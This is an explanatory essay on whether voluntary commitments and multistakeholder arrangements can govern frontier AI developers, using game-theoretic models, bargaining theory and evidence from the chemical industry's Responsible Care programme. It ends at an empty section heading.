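# Whether voluntary or multistakeholder arrangements can govern AI developers

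## What are voluntary and multistakeholder arrangements, and what must they achieve?

AI developers work under many rules that no legislature wrote. Some are voluntary commitments, in which a company publicly promises to follow a practice that no law requires. The company may have written the rule itself or promised a government to follow it, and it may withdraw the commitment. Other rules come from multistakeholder arrangements, which are bodies or processes in which companies, governments, technical experts and civil groups make or oversee rules together. The two often overlap, since a company may volunteer to follow a standard that a multistakeholder committee wrote.

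In a prominent example, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House at the end of September 2026. The four-point plan centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for its major developers, meaning rules that companies write, and usually enforce, for themselves.

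### From one company's promise to a statute

Writers on regulation disagree about what counts as self-regulation. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, includes any group of firms that agrees to follow a set of rules, even if a law obliges firms to join. Mohanty's study of AI self-regulation in India is stricter, requiring that firms be free to stay out and that no court may enforce the rules. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced, defined self-regulation as businesses, unions or non-governmental organizations adopting common guidelines among themselves. It used a separate term, co-regulation, for cases where a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognized parties of the same kind with attaining them.

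The OECD treats these arrangements as a continuum. Seven points along it are enough for AI, from one company's promise, the loosest, to statute, the strictest. A company's promise may take the form of a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, often to a government, as leading developers did at the White House in July 2023. An industry code is a set of rules that a trade body writes for its members; advertisers in many countries have one. A multistakeholder standard comes from a committee on which companies hold only some of the seats. Co-regulation gives some legal effect to rules that industry helped to draft. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body with compulsory membership, legally binding rules and oversight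 by a government agency.

| Form | Who writes the rule? | Who checks? | Who can punish? | Can a company leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's promise | The company | The company, and any outsider it lets in | Nobody under the promise itself; customers, staff and the press may react | Yes, by changing its own policy |
| Joint pledge | The companies, often with a government | Each company, unless the pledge provides for an auditor | Nobody under the pledge itself; signatories risk their reputation | Yes, with some bad publicity |
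| Industry code | A trade body | The trade body or an auditor it hires | The trade body, by censure or expulsion | Yes, by resigning |
| Multistakeholder standard | A mixed committee | Certifiers or customers | Whoever insists on the standard, such as a large buyer | Yes, unless it needs that buyer |
| Co-regulation | Industry, within aims that a law sets | An industry body, a public authority, or both | The public authority | It can leave the code but not the law behind it |
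| Supervised SRO | The industry body, under agency oversight | The industry body, under agency oversight | The industry body, with the agency behind it | Only by leaving the business |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator | A regulator and the courts | Only by leaving the jurisdiction |

A rule can move down this table over time. The American toy industry's association wrote a safety standard in 1976. It later became a formal standard overseen by a committee that includes consumer organizations, medical experts and government representatives. In 2012, according to the OECD, a federal agency made it mandatory.

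In the top rows, the company itself fills most of the columns. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises frontier laboratories on these grounds, arguing that they design the commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results, and that no institution can compel them to modify, delay or withdraw a release. This describes the commitments fairly but understates what governments can do. On 12 June 2026 the US government took export-control action prompted by concern over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) describes that episode and also notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can already act against deceptive claims about AI. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American industries,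 so it has an interest in promoting them, but its main distinction is still useful. A developer that lets officials look at a model before release has given them information, but has not thereby accepted a standard, an independent verdict or a penalty.

### Who the developers are, and why governments left the rules voluntary

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six companies signed in September. Five are best known in this field for the models they train, while Nvidia mainly supplies the chips. No Chinese developer signed. Having few developers should help, since the OECD lists a small number of firms among the conditions that make self-regulation manageable. It also warns of low coverage and of free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without practising it. One strong rival outside a pledge is enough to raise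 both concerns.

Governments turned to voluntary rules partly because new capabilities appear faster than agencies can write regulations, and partly because regulating AI takes expertise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and that even the people who build a system may find its safety extremely hard to measure.

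The United States is also deadlocked. In mid-September 2026 technology executives were publicly asking for regulation, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington in response. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that one Senate committee was holding bipartisan talks but that there was no wider agreement. Two weeks later the Speaker of the House appeared beside the executives at the White House. He pledged "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

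Deadlock cannot be the whole explanation, because the European Union passed the AI Act and still relied on industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to timing. General-purpose AI entered the Act late in the legislative process, the provisions on it were underspecified, and industry then did much to shape the accompanying code of practice. This reliance on industry seems at odds with a 2003 agreement between the EU institutions, which ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation wherever fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake.

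### The test: a cost the developer would have avoided

An arrangement governs a developer if it makes the developer accept a burden it would otherwise have avoided, such as paying for tests, delaying a launch by a month, keeping a product off the market, or publishing an embarrassing result. A promise to do what a company had already planned does not govern the company, even if the company keeps it.

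The idea comes from the study of treaties. Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most treaties require little of states. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it obliges states to depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of a school-board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that cut rehearsals than in one that didn't, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The under-rehearsed orchestras may have chosen easier music. In their model of two states that agree to cut tariffs, deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the agreement, so deep promises need much heavier enforcement than shallow ones.

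A rule can pass this test by imposing a real cost on companies, yet protect nobody because it makes them pay for the wrong precautions. A forum in which developers share warnings about hackers may do a lot of good but still fail the test, because every member wanted to take part anyway.

Signing a commitment, complying with it and reducing harm are separate achievements. Suppose a developer signs a promise to check each new model, before release, for any ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It complies by running the checks, but harm falls only if the checks can detect the danger and the developer acts on a bad result. A promise can also help even when the developer breaks it. A company that promised to check every model but checked only four out of five might have checked none without the promise.

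### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, so comparing signatories with non-signatories will not show whether the pledge works. A developer with a large testing team gives up almost nothing by pledging to test, while a developer without one would have to build it. If only the first signs, a later survey will find that signatories test more, though the pledge may have had no effect.

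Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem with better data than is yet available for AI. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty agree not to restrict current international payments, such as those for imports. Earlier research by the political scientist Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein used yearly records for up to 133 member states between 1967 and 1997 and found that states changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and from then on their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. Once she controlled for the unmeasured traits that lead a state to sign, the legal commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

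The Fund pressed its members to remove restrictions before they signed, so it may have caused some of the early change even if signing did not. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) made the broader objection that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. Evidence of selection therefore doesn't show that a treaty has no effect, but it does raise the standard of proof. A good record among signatories is weak evidence that a pledge governs, and much stronger evidence would be a developer that changes course after signing and accepts a burden it had earlier refused.

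The choice of cases can also introduce selection bias. The OECD drew its lessons from 23 self-regulation schemes, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and it says the set leaves out areas where self-regulation had not been effective.

### Why each developer ships early

Developers who all want safer AI might still need someone to make them do the work it requires. To see why, imagine two developers, A and B, each with a new model. Each must decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to complete its safety tests or ship early. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

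| | B completes tests | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A completes tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A ships early** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to test, A earns 3 by testing or 5 by shipping early, so A ships early. If A expects B to ship early, A earns 0 by testing or 1 by shipping early, so A again ships early. B reasons the same way, so both ship early and each earns 1. If both had tested, each would have earned 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that only the order of the payoffs matters: the lone defector does best, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors, and the lone cooperator.

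Askell and colleagues, who analysed AI safety as a collective-action problem of this kind, put trust first among the factors that favour cooperation, but trust is not enough in this game. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from testing and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from shipping early. Shipping early is therefore better by 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever A believes and largest when A trusts B completely. Exchanging promises might raise *p*, but it does not change the payoffs.

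If fines or lost customers reduce a developer's payoff from shipping early by more than 2, each developer does better to test whatever its rival does. When the rival tests, the payoff from shipping early falls from 5 to below the 3 from testing. When the rival ships early, it falls from 1 to below the 0 from testing. A penalty of 1.5 would be too small, because a developer confident that its rival was testing would still gain by shipping early.

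Askell and colleagues concede that the game does not necessarily describe AI development. Coming second can sometimes be profitable, and they suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make failure expensive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) considered the same dilemma for rival states but rejected it because racing is dangerous for the winner too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this danger with two profit-seeking firms whose profits both end if a disaster strikes. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. Either racing or restraint can be sustained when the risk is moderate, but racing cannot when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do. The dilemma therefore fits best where developers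 think the shared danger is small or that most of the harm will fall on other people.

Competition does not always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which competition among firms that build products on top of an AI model generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But the frontier developer, which supplies the underlying AI model, may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of its spending.

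There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a repeated race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. An analysis not planned in advance found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had made one in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The participants were volunteers in an experiment, not executives launching a product, so the results are suggestive at most.

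The two-developer game also has only one round and no government. Real developers face each other again with every new model. They also face the threat that government will legislate or intervene if private parties do not solve a problem themselves, which political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy.

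## What makes a company keep a rule that no law imposes?

Developers who will face each other again have a reason for restraint that the one-round game leaves out. Suppose A and B each release a new model in every round, with the same payoffs as before, and both have promised to test. Each will keep testing as long as the other does, but after a single breach will ship early in every later round.

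Whether A keeps its promise then depends on how much later rounds matter to it. Let *w* be the weight A gives the next round compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A payoff of 3 is worth 3*w* today if it comes in the next round, 3*w*² if it comes a round later, and so on. A company will have a low *w* if it is short of cash or doubts there will be a next round. If A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the coming model will settle the contest for good, its *w* is at most about 0.67, however patient its owners are.

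If A keeps the promise, it earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If A breaks it, it earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that A does at least as well by keeping the promise when 3 is at least 5 − 4*w*, or when *w* is at least 0.5. When *w* is 0.5, the 2 that A gains by cheating today equals the value of losing 2 in every later round.

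This assumes that B notices the breach at once, but a skipped test is easy to hide. If B takes three rounds to find out, A collects 5 three times before cooperation ends. A then does at least as well by keeping the promise only if *w*³ is at least 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.79. The minimum *w* is 0.71 for a delay of two rounds and 0.89 for a delay of six. The developer with a *w* of 0.67 would therefore keep the promise if its rival would notice a breach immediately, but break it if it could hide the breach for two rounds.

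The punishment also has to last more than one round. If B responds to a breach by shipping early for one round and then forgives, A gains 2 today and loses 2*w* tomorrow, so A still gains by cheating at any *w* below 1. Two rounds of punishment are enough if *w* is at least 0.62. But B also loses by punishing A, since it gets 1 instead of 3 in each round of punishment, and A may reasonably guess that B will soon want to negotiate.

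Repetition has other limits. If both developers know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to test in that round. Skipping tests in the round before then puts no future cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so neither developer tests at all. Even two very patient developers will ship early in every round if each expects the other to do so. With six developers instead of two, ending cooperation punishes the four or five that kept their word along with the one that broke it.

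A penalty aimed at the offender avoids most of these difficulties. As the one-round game showed, a penalty above 2 that is certain to be imposed makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does, and it works on impatient companies too. But few penalties are certain, and if inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 8. Smaller penalties still help when play repeats. Suppose every early release costs its developer 1, perhaps in lost sales. A breach then earns 4 once and nothing afterwards, so the *w* that A needs falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

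Monitoring matters at least as much as the severity of penalties. An arrangement that cannot fine anyone can still improve behaviour if it means breaches are discovered sooner, whereas a large fine has no effect on breaches that nobody finds. A promise to "test thoroughly" is hard to monitor and to penalise, because even a rival with full access might not be able to tell whether the developer had broken it.

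### Penalties that need no government

Both governments and markets can penalize companies. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, teaching notes from a Delhi commerce college that follow Charles Kolstad's economics textbook, separates voluntary measures that depend on a regulator from those motivated only by the market. It lists consumers, employees, competitors and investors as the sources of market pressure.

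Consumers can punish a company only for what they know and care about. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel 2010), a study of private rule-making where states are weak, found that consumer pressure is strongest on companies that have a brand to protect and sell in countries whose buyers care about the issue. Campaigners can shame such companies into keeping their commitments. Buyers of AI can judge whether a model writes good code, but they cannot easily judge whether its developer ran all its safety tests. The people a dangerous model would hurt may never have been its customers.

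When outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, they judge the industry as a whole, so one company's scandal hurts all of them. Börzel gives the example of South African mining companies, which put considerable pressure on one another because a single bad company can lower the whole sector's share prices. A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want rules for its rivals, but less reason to follow them itself. If one of five equal firms gains at least 2 by shipping early, and the resulting scandal costs the five firms 10 in total, the firm that caused it loses 2 and is no worse off, while the other four lose 8 between them.

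A label can turn that shared reputation into something companies have to earn. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed this idea in their work on "green clubs", voluntary environmental programmes whose members accept costs beyond what the law requires. In return, members may use the programme's name, which buyers, neighbours and officials take as a sign of good conduct. Unlike an industry's general reputation, which benefits free-riders as much as anyone, the name is available only to members.

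A club's standard must be strict enough for the label to mean something but not so strict that hardly anyone joins. The club must also stop members from taking the label and skipping the work, which Potoski and Prakash thought required outside audits, publication of the results and sanctions. Suppose the label is worth 3 to a company and the work costs 2. An honest member gains 1, while a cheat gains 3 unless an auditor catches it and takes the label away, so complying is the better choice only if auditors catch at least two cheats in three. Few voluntary programmes inspect their members nearly that closely, although a member that expects to lose the label for many years if caught needs less monitoring.

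Clubs also face the selection problem. SRCC notes that the rewards of voluntary programmes are usually modest, so they attract only some companies, and the best performers are the most likely to join. A club can therefore have excellent members without affecting the worst polluters.

Some private parties, called gatekeepers, can shut a company out of something it needs. A browser maker, for example, can remove a firm from its list of trusted certificates. Insurers and large customers can exert similar pressure. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, counted private contracts and insurance policies among the forces that lead companies to follow standards they didn't help write. Börzel describes mining companies that made joint ventures with Chinese firms conditional on certain social standards. A gatekeeper can quickly impose a large penalty on a developer without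 asking other developers to give up any profit. But a gatekeeper usually has its own business interests. A cloud company that cuts off a developer loses a customer, and it may also own a share of that developer.

Unlike outsiders, staff can see whether the company ran the tests, and if their skills are scarce, the company has reason to take a threat to leave seriously. Investors can sell their shares or refuse new money. Both groups can therefore change the company's incentives, but they usually profit from a successful launch, so depending on what they want, they can push the company to ship early as easily as to test.

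Private penalties can also weaken each other. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty modelled clients who can discipline their agents, such as brokers, either through the agents' reputations or through investigations. Investigations cost money but are precise, because they penalize only agents found to have cheated. If the agents set up an industry body to investigate themselves, they can end up better off and their clients worse off, because the body's investigations crowd out the reputational penalties. An industry that sets up its own inspectorate may therefore be replacing reputational penalties, which it fears, with more precise investigations under its own control.

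### Bargaining under a threat

Political scientists have mostly looked to government for the penalty that voluntary rules lack. Börzel traces the idea of a "shadow of hierarchy" to the German scholars Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, and especially to Scharpf's work in the 1990s. Hierarchy means the ability to impose a decision on people who object to it, which ultimately rests on the state's power to coerce. Companies negotiating without officials present may still reach a different agreement than they otherwise would, because they know that government could impose one.

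Börzel argues that the threat of an imposed rule helps companies both to agree on a common rule and to keep it. Negotiating one takes time and money, and the result rarely suits everyone, so companies accept a compromise only if they expect an imposed rule to be worse. The threat then discourages members from going back on the agreement, which matters because trade associations seldom have strong enough sanctions of their own. Government can also review what the companies have agreed and reject it if it serves only them.

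The more easily a government can impose a rule, the more companies want a deal and the less the government needs one. Börzel therefore concludes that these arrangements need a government with enough power to frighten companies, but not so much that officials would rather legislate than bargain.

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) treats the threat of legislation as part of a bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm. In a simple version, the regulator offers an agreement and the firm accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the legislature may pass a law, with a probability both sides know. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it no more than the probability of the law multiplied by the law's cost. If the law would cost 100 and has a 0.4 chance of passing, the firm will accept a voluntary cost of up to 40. If the chance falls to 0.1, it will accept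 only up to 10.

These figures are the most the firm will pay. The public may get good value for that money, because a firm that chooses its own methods can often cut pollution more cheaply than a law would allow. In an exercise in the SRCC notes, each unit of pollution removed costs the firm 20 under a law but 10 under an agreement. Removing *a* units brings the public benefits of 100*a* − *a*²/2, and the law has a 0.5 chance of passing.

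The best law would require 80 units, the point at which the benefit of one more unit has fallen to its cost of 20. Complying would cost the firm 1,600, so the firm would spend up to 800 to avoid a 0.5 chance of that law. Under an agreement, 800 pays for 80 units, so the firm would volunteer up to 80 units, as much as the law would require. The regulator should accept anything from 20 units up, because 20 units already give the public as much net benefit as a 0.5 chance of the law. (The exercise's own answers differ, but they do not follow from its formulas.) Where the two sides settle between 20 and 80 units depends on who bargains better. If the probability of the law is only 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 4 and 16 units.

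In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that firms generally agree to larger pollution cuts when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cuts can reach the best level for society, but they may not. Segerson and Miceli also found that free-riding can make agreement less likely when several firms are involved. Suppose five firms each face a 0.4 chance of a law that would cost them 100, and the government will not impose it if four of them clean up. Each firm would prefer to let the other four do it, because it would then avoid an expected cost of 40 without paying anything. If two or more hold out, too few firms clean up and there is no agreement.

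A company can also lobby to make the threatened law less likely. If the firm facing a 0.4 chance of a law costing 100 can reduce that chance to 0.1 by spending 10 on lobbying, it then needs to accept a voluntary cost of only 10, and its total burden falls from as much as 40 to 20. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, included lobbying in a model of this kind and also allowed for the fact that most voluntary agreements are not legally binding. In his model, an agreement never achieves the best outcome for society, but it can do better than legislation passed by a Congress that the polluter has lobbied.

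### Just enough to keep government out

Segerson and Miceli studied whether a firm would sign. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how strictly an industry body chooses to enforce the rules it already has. The model is meant to describe organizations such as the New York Stock Exchange, to which the US government delegated parts of financial regulation.

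In the model, an agent invests money for a client who cannot see the result. The agent can report a good result as a poor one and keep the difference. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) explain in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* that the client can keep the agent honest by punishing lies or by paying a generous fee when the agent reports a good result. Punishment is cheaper for the client, but it works only if somebody investigates. The industry body decides how often to investigate, and because it serves the agents, it does so rarely. Clients therefore have to rely on generous fees. The agents would otherwise compete with one another, but their control of enforcement gives them something like a monopoly.

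Now suppose the government can also investigate, after seeing how often the industry body does. Government investigations cost more because officials know less about the business, and clients end up bearing that cost. To keep the government out of its market, the industry body investigates exactly as often as the government would have done alone, which leaves the government no reason to investigate. Clients get much better protection without any government investigations, as long as the government remains able to carry them out.

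With the numbers Van Koten and Ortmann chose for the main version of the model, the industry body would investigate 32% of suspicious reports if left to itself and 67% under the threat of government investigation. If the cost of a government investigation rises from 40 to 55, the industry body needs to investigate only 54% to keep the government out. The government's competence therefore limits how strictly the industry enforces its rules. By the same logic, a government that could not tell whether a developer's safety tests were any good would get little from threatening to inspect them.

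They then tested the prediction on 168 people in a Prague laboratory. Half played the industry body and half the government, over ten rounds with changing partners, and the industry body always moved first. In the early rounds, usually fewer than half of the pairs made the choices that the model predicts. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Players in the government role learned quickly, and more than 90% of their choices in the last two rounds were the best available reply. Those playing the industry body had more trouble because they had to predict how the government would respond.

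The researchers concluded that the results matched the predictions. People did move in the predicted direction, but 40% or more of the pairs were still not behaving as predicted at the end. The experiment also made the threat unusually clear. Each player could see both sides' payoffs, and a government that wanted to investigate could simply do so. Real companies have to guess whether officials will act, and they can spend money to prevent it.

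### What happens to the threat after the companies agree

In 2008 the political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert examined voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. The prospect of legislation prompted companies in both industries to agree. That threat weakened once the agreements had forestalled legislation.

In the bargaining model, a firm facing a 0.4 chance of a law that would cost it 100 has an expected cost of 40, so it might sincerely accept a voluntary cost of 30. If the agreement satisfies politicians and they turn to other things, the chance of a law may fall to 0.1, leaving the firm paying 30 to avoid an expected cost of 10. The firm will then want to do less, unless something else, such as customers or a gatekeeper, holds it to the agreement. A threat strong enough to produce an agreement may therefore be too weak to sustain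 it, partly because the agreement itself makes the law less likely. Legislators can reduce the problem by setting a date to review the agreement or by keeping a bill ready, though both require them to stay interested.

Héritier and Eckert's cases fit the common view that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when a strong threat accompanies them. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of the research, cites several scholars who argue this. If this were always true, governments could improve any voluntary scheme by threatening its members more convincingly.

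Meyer found a case, involving freight containers, in which a convincing threat had the opposite effect. The standard international container does not fit the pallets that European companies use, so European lorry, rail and shipping firms had developed many incompatible containers. In the mid-1990s, firms that specialised in combining road and rail transport began work on a common design in a committee of CEN, the European standards organization. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement. Their longer container would have held up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international one, and cranes could have lifted it and ships could have stacked it.

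In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard, which companies would have been free to ignore. But it hinted that it might later reward or enforce the standard's use, and refused to say how. Rumours spread of tax incentives and of a ban on other containers after a few years. The industry took the threat seriously, because the Commission's transport department had broad powers and a reputation for imposing legislation.

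Companies that had ignored the committee now had a reason to join it. Road hauliers, coastal shippers and canal operators wanted to change or stop a standard that might become compulsory. The consensus in the committee collapsed, and CEN never called a vote. Opponents also took their case to politicians, which was cheaper than sending engineers to a technical committee. Canal operators argued that many barges would fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrower to fit their ships' holds, which meant it could no longer carry the pallets it was designed to carry. The member states' governments dropped the proposal after one round of discussion, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008.

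Meyer draws two explanations from this. First, a company may welcome a law that hurts its competitors more than itself, as some of the firms behind the new container probably did, whereas the usual theory assumes that companies want above all to avoid legislation. Second, the theory overlooks how much private agreement can depend on keeping people out. A few like-minded firms had agreed because the others had not bothered to come. The threat of legislation raised the stakes, which brought in firms with different interests. Legislation also required the consent of the Parliament and the member states, which gave opponents more chances to block it.

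The case is a real exception to the theory, but a narrower one than it first looks. The Commission threatened everyone else with the container designers' own rule, so the designers faced nothing worse than that rule. In Segerson and Miceli's bargain, the firm that must agree is also the firm that the law would hurt. When the Commission intervened, the committee had gone six years without turning its preliminary agreement into a standard, so it may already have been in difficulty. A container standard also creates losers even when everyone wants a standard, because companies must choose one design over another. A rule that requires every developer to report serious accidents does this much less.

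A government that wants an agreement should therefore threaten something that every company involved would dislike more than the agreement. That will be difficult when the companies differ. A large AI developer that already has a testing department might welcome a law requiring testing, while a smaller competitor might fight both the law and the voluntary rule. Meyer concluded only that a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation to succeed, not that governments should leave industry alone. The container's failure was not entirely a loss, since the firms that joined late had interests at stake and the original agreement had been easy partly because nobody had consulted them.

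### When the state is weak

If private rules depend on a threat from government, they should be hardest to sustain where government is weak, because companies there have little to fear from legislation. Börzel calls this a dilemma, and perhaps a paradox, since these places also need private rules most. Officials there may also avoid working with companies because a rich partner could capture a weak government.

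A state can be weak in this sense without being poor. Börzel points out that a government's capacity to act depends partly on how many people can block a decision. A wealthy country with a deadlocked legislature may easily collect taxes and police its streets but still pose little threat to a particular industry. In the bargaining model, a company responds to the chance that a law will pass, which it estimates more from the state of politics than from the size of the treasury.

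*Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) argued that scholars had consistently overlooked substitutes for the shadow of hierarchy. Brand reputation and peer pressure, as in the South African mines, are two of them. Another is the fear that nobody will act at all, which Börzel calls a shadow of anarchy. A company whose business depends on a public good may have to supply it if no one else will. Multinational companies in South Africa, for example, invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS when the government was not dealing with it. But they confined prevention and treatment to their own employees and their families until social pressure pushed them to go further. Companies acting from this motive will protect what they need for themselves, which may be much less than the public needs.

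The threat of legislation can also come from a foreign government. Börzel had in mind multinational companies that operate in weak states but have their headquarters in strong ones, where legislators can hold them to account. The reverse can apply to an American AI developer, which may face little prospect of a federal law at home but sells its models in the European Union. A foreign threat still relies on the shadow of hierarchy, because it requires a capable state somewhere.

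Börzel left it to comparative case studies to establish how far any of these substitutes can go. In a later work, *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (2012), she accepted that the threat of imposed rules may have equivalents but argued that statehood involves more than that threat. In *Governance Under Anarchy* (2021), Börzel and Risse attributed good government in places with weak states to fair and transparent institutions, rulers whom people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens.

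According to Börzel, the political scientist Margaret Levi holds that people trust one another to obey common rules because they believe the government can enforce them. Trust can reduce the need for inspectors, but if Levi is right, companies with no enforcer cannot count on it as a substitute.

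## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

The chemical industry is the best test of whether companies keep a common rule when nobody enforces it. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the major companies realised they could do little about this alone. In October 1989, their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

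Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up certain procedures but did not limit how much pollution they could release. Each company chose its own targets, so using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Every year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. By 2000 the association had not expelled any company for ignoring the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

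### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from manufacturing plants, including plants whose owners never joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Responsible Care had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

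Large and well-known companies were more likely to join this green club, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them harder to tell from the rest.

After joining Responsible Care, companies reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left partway through, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made its members cleaner, but their results give little reason to think it made them dirtier.

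Total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly 50% over the period, but the total alone does not show that self-regulation worked. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If it did, or if fear of new laws was pushing every company to clean up, comparing members with non-members would miss the benefit, because that comparison measures only the effect of membership.

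Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the selection problem, using records for 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Companies might have joined because they expected to find pollution hard to cut, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The researchers therefore looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, which would also bring the owner's Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

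By this method, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back by between three and four years. The method fails if cleaning up in New Jersey teaches a company how to clean up more cheaply in Louisiana, although statistical checks in an earlier draft found no sign of this.

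The size of the effect is less certain than the published figure suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and did not find an average effect on pollution intensity distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, which excludes the published estimate of a 15.1% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be a small improvement for a programme with more than 100 recommended practices.

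Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, which still implies savings of $180 million a year.

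Companies in Responsible Care seem to have had fewer accidents without polluting less. One likely reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Members also met often to exchange advice, which is most useful to a company that already wants to solve the problem. Preventing accidents spared people from injury, but it is weak evidence that Responsible Care governed its members, if governing a company means making it accept a burden it would otherwise have avoided.

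### What outside auditors added

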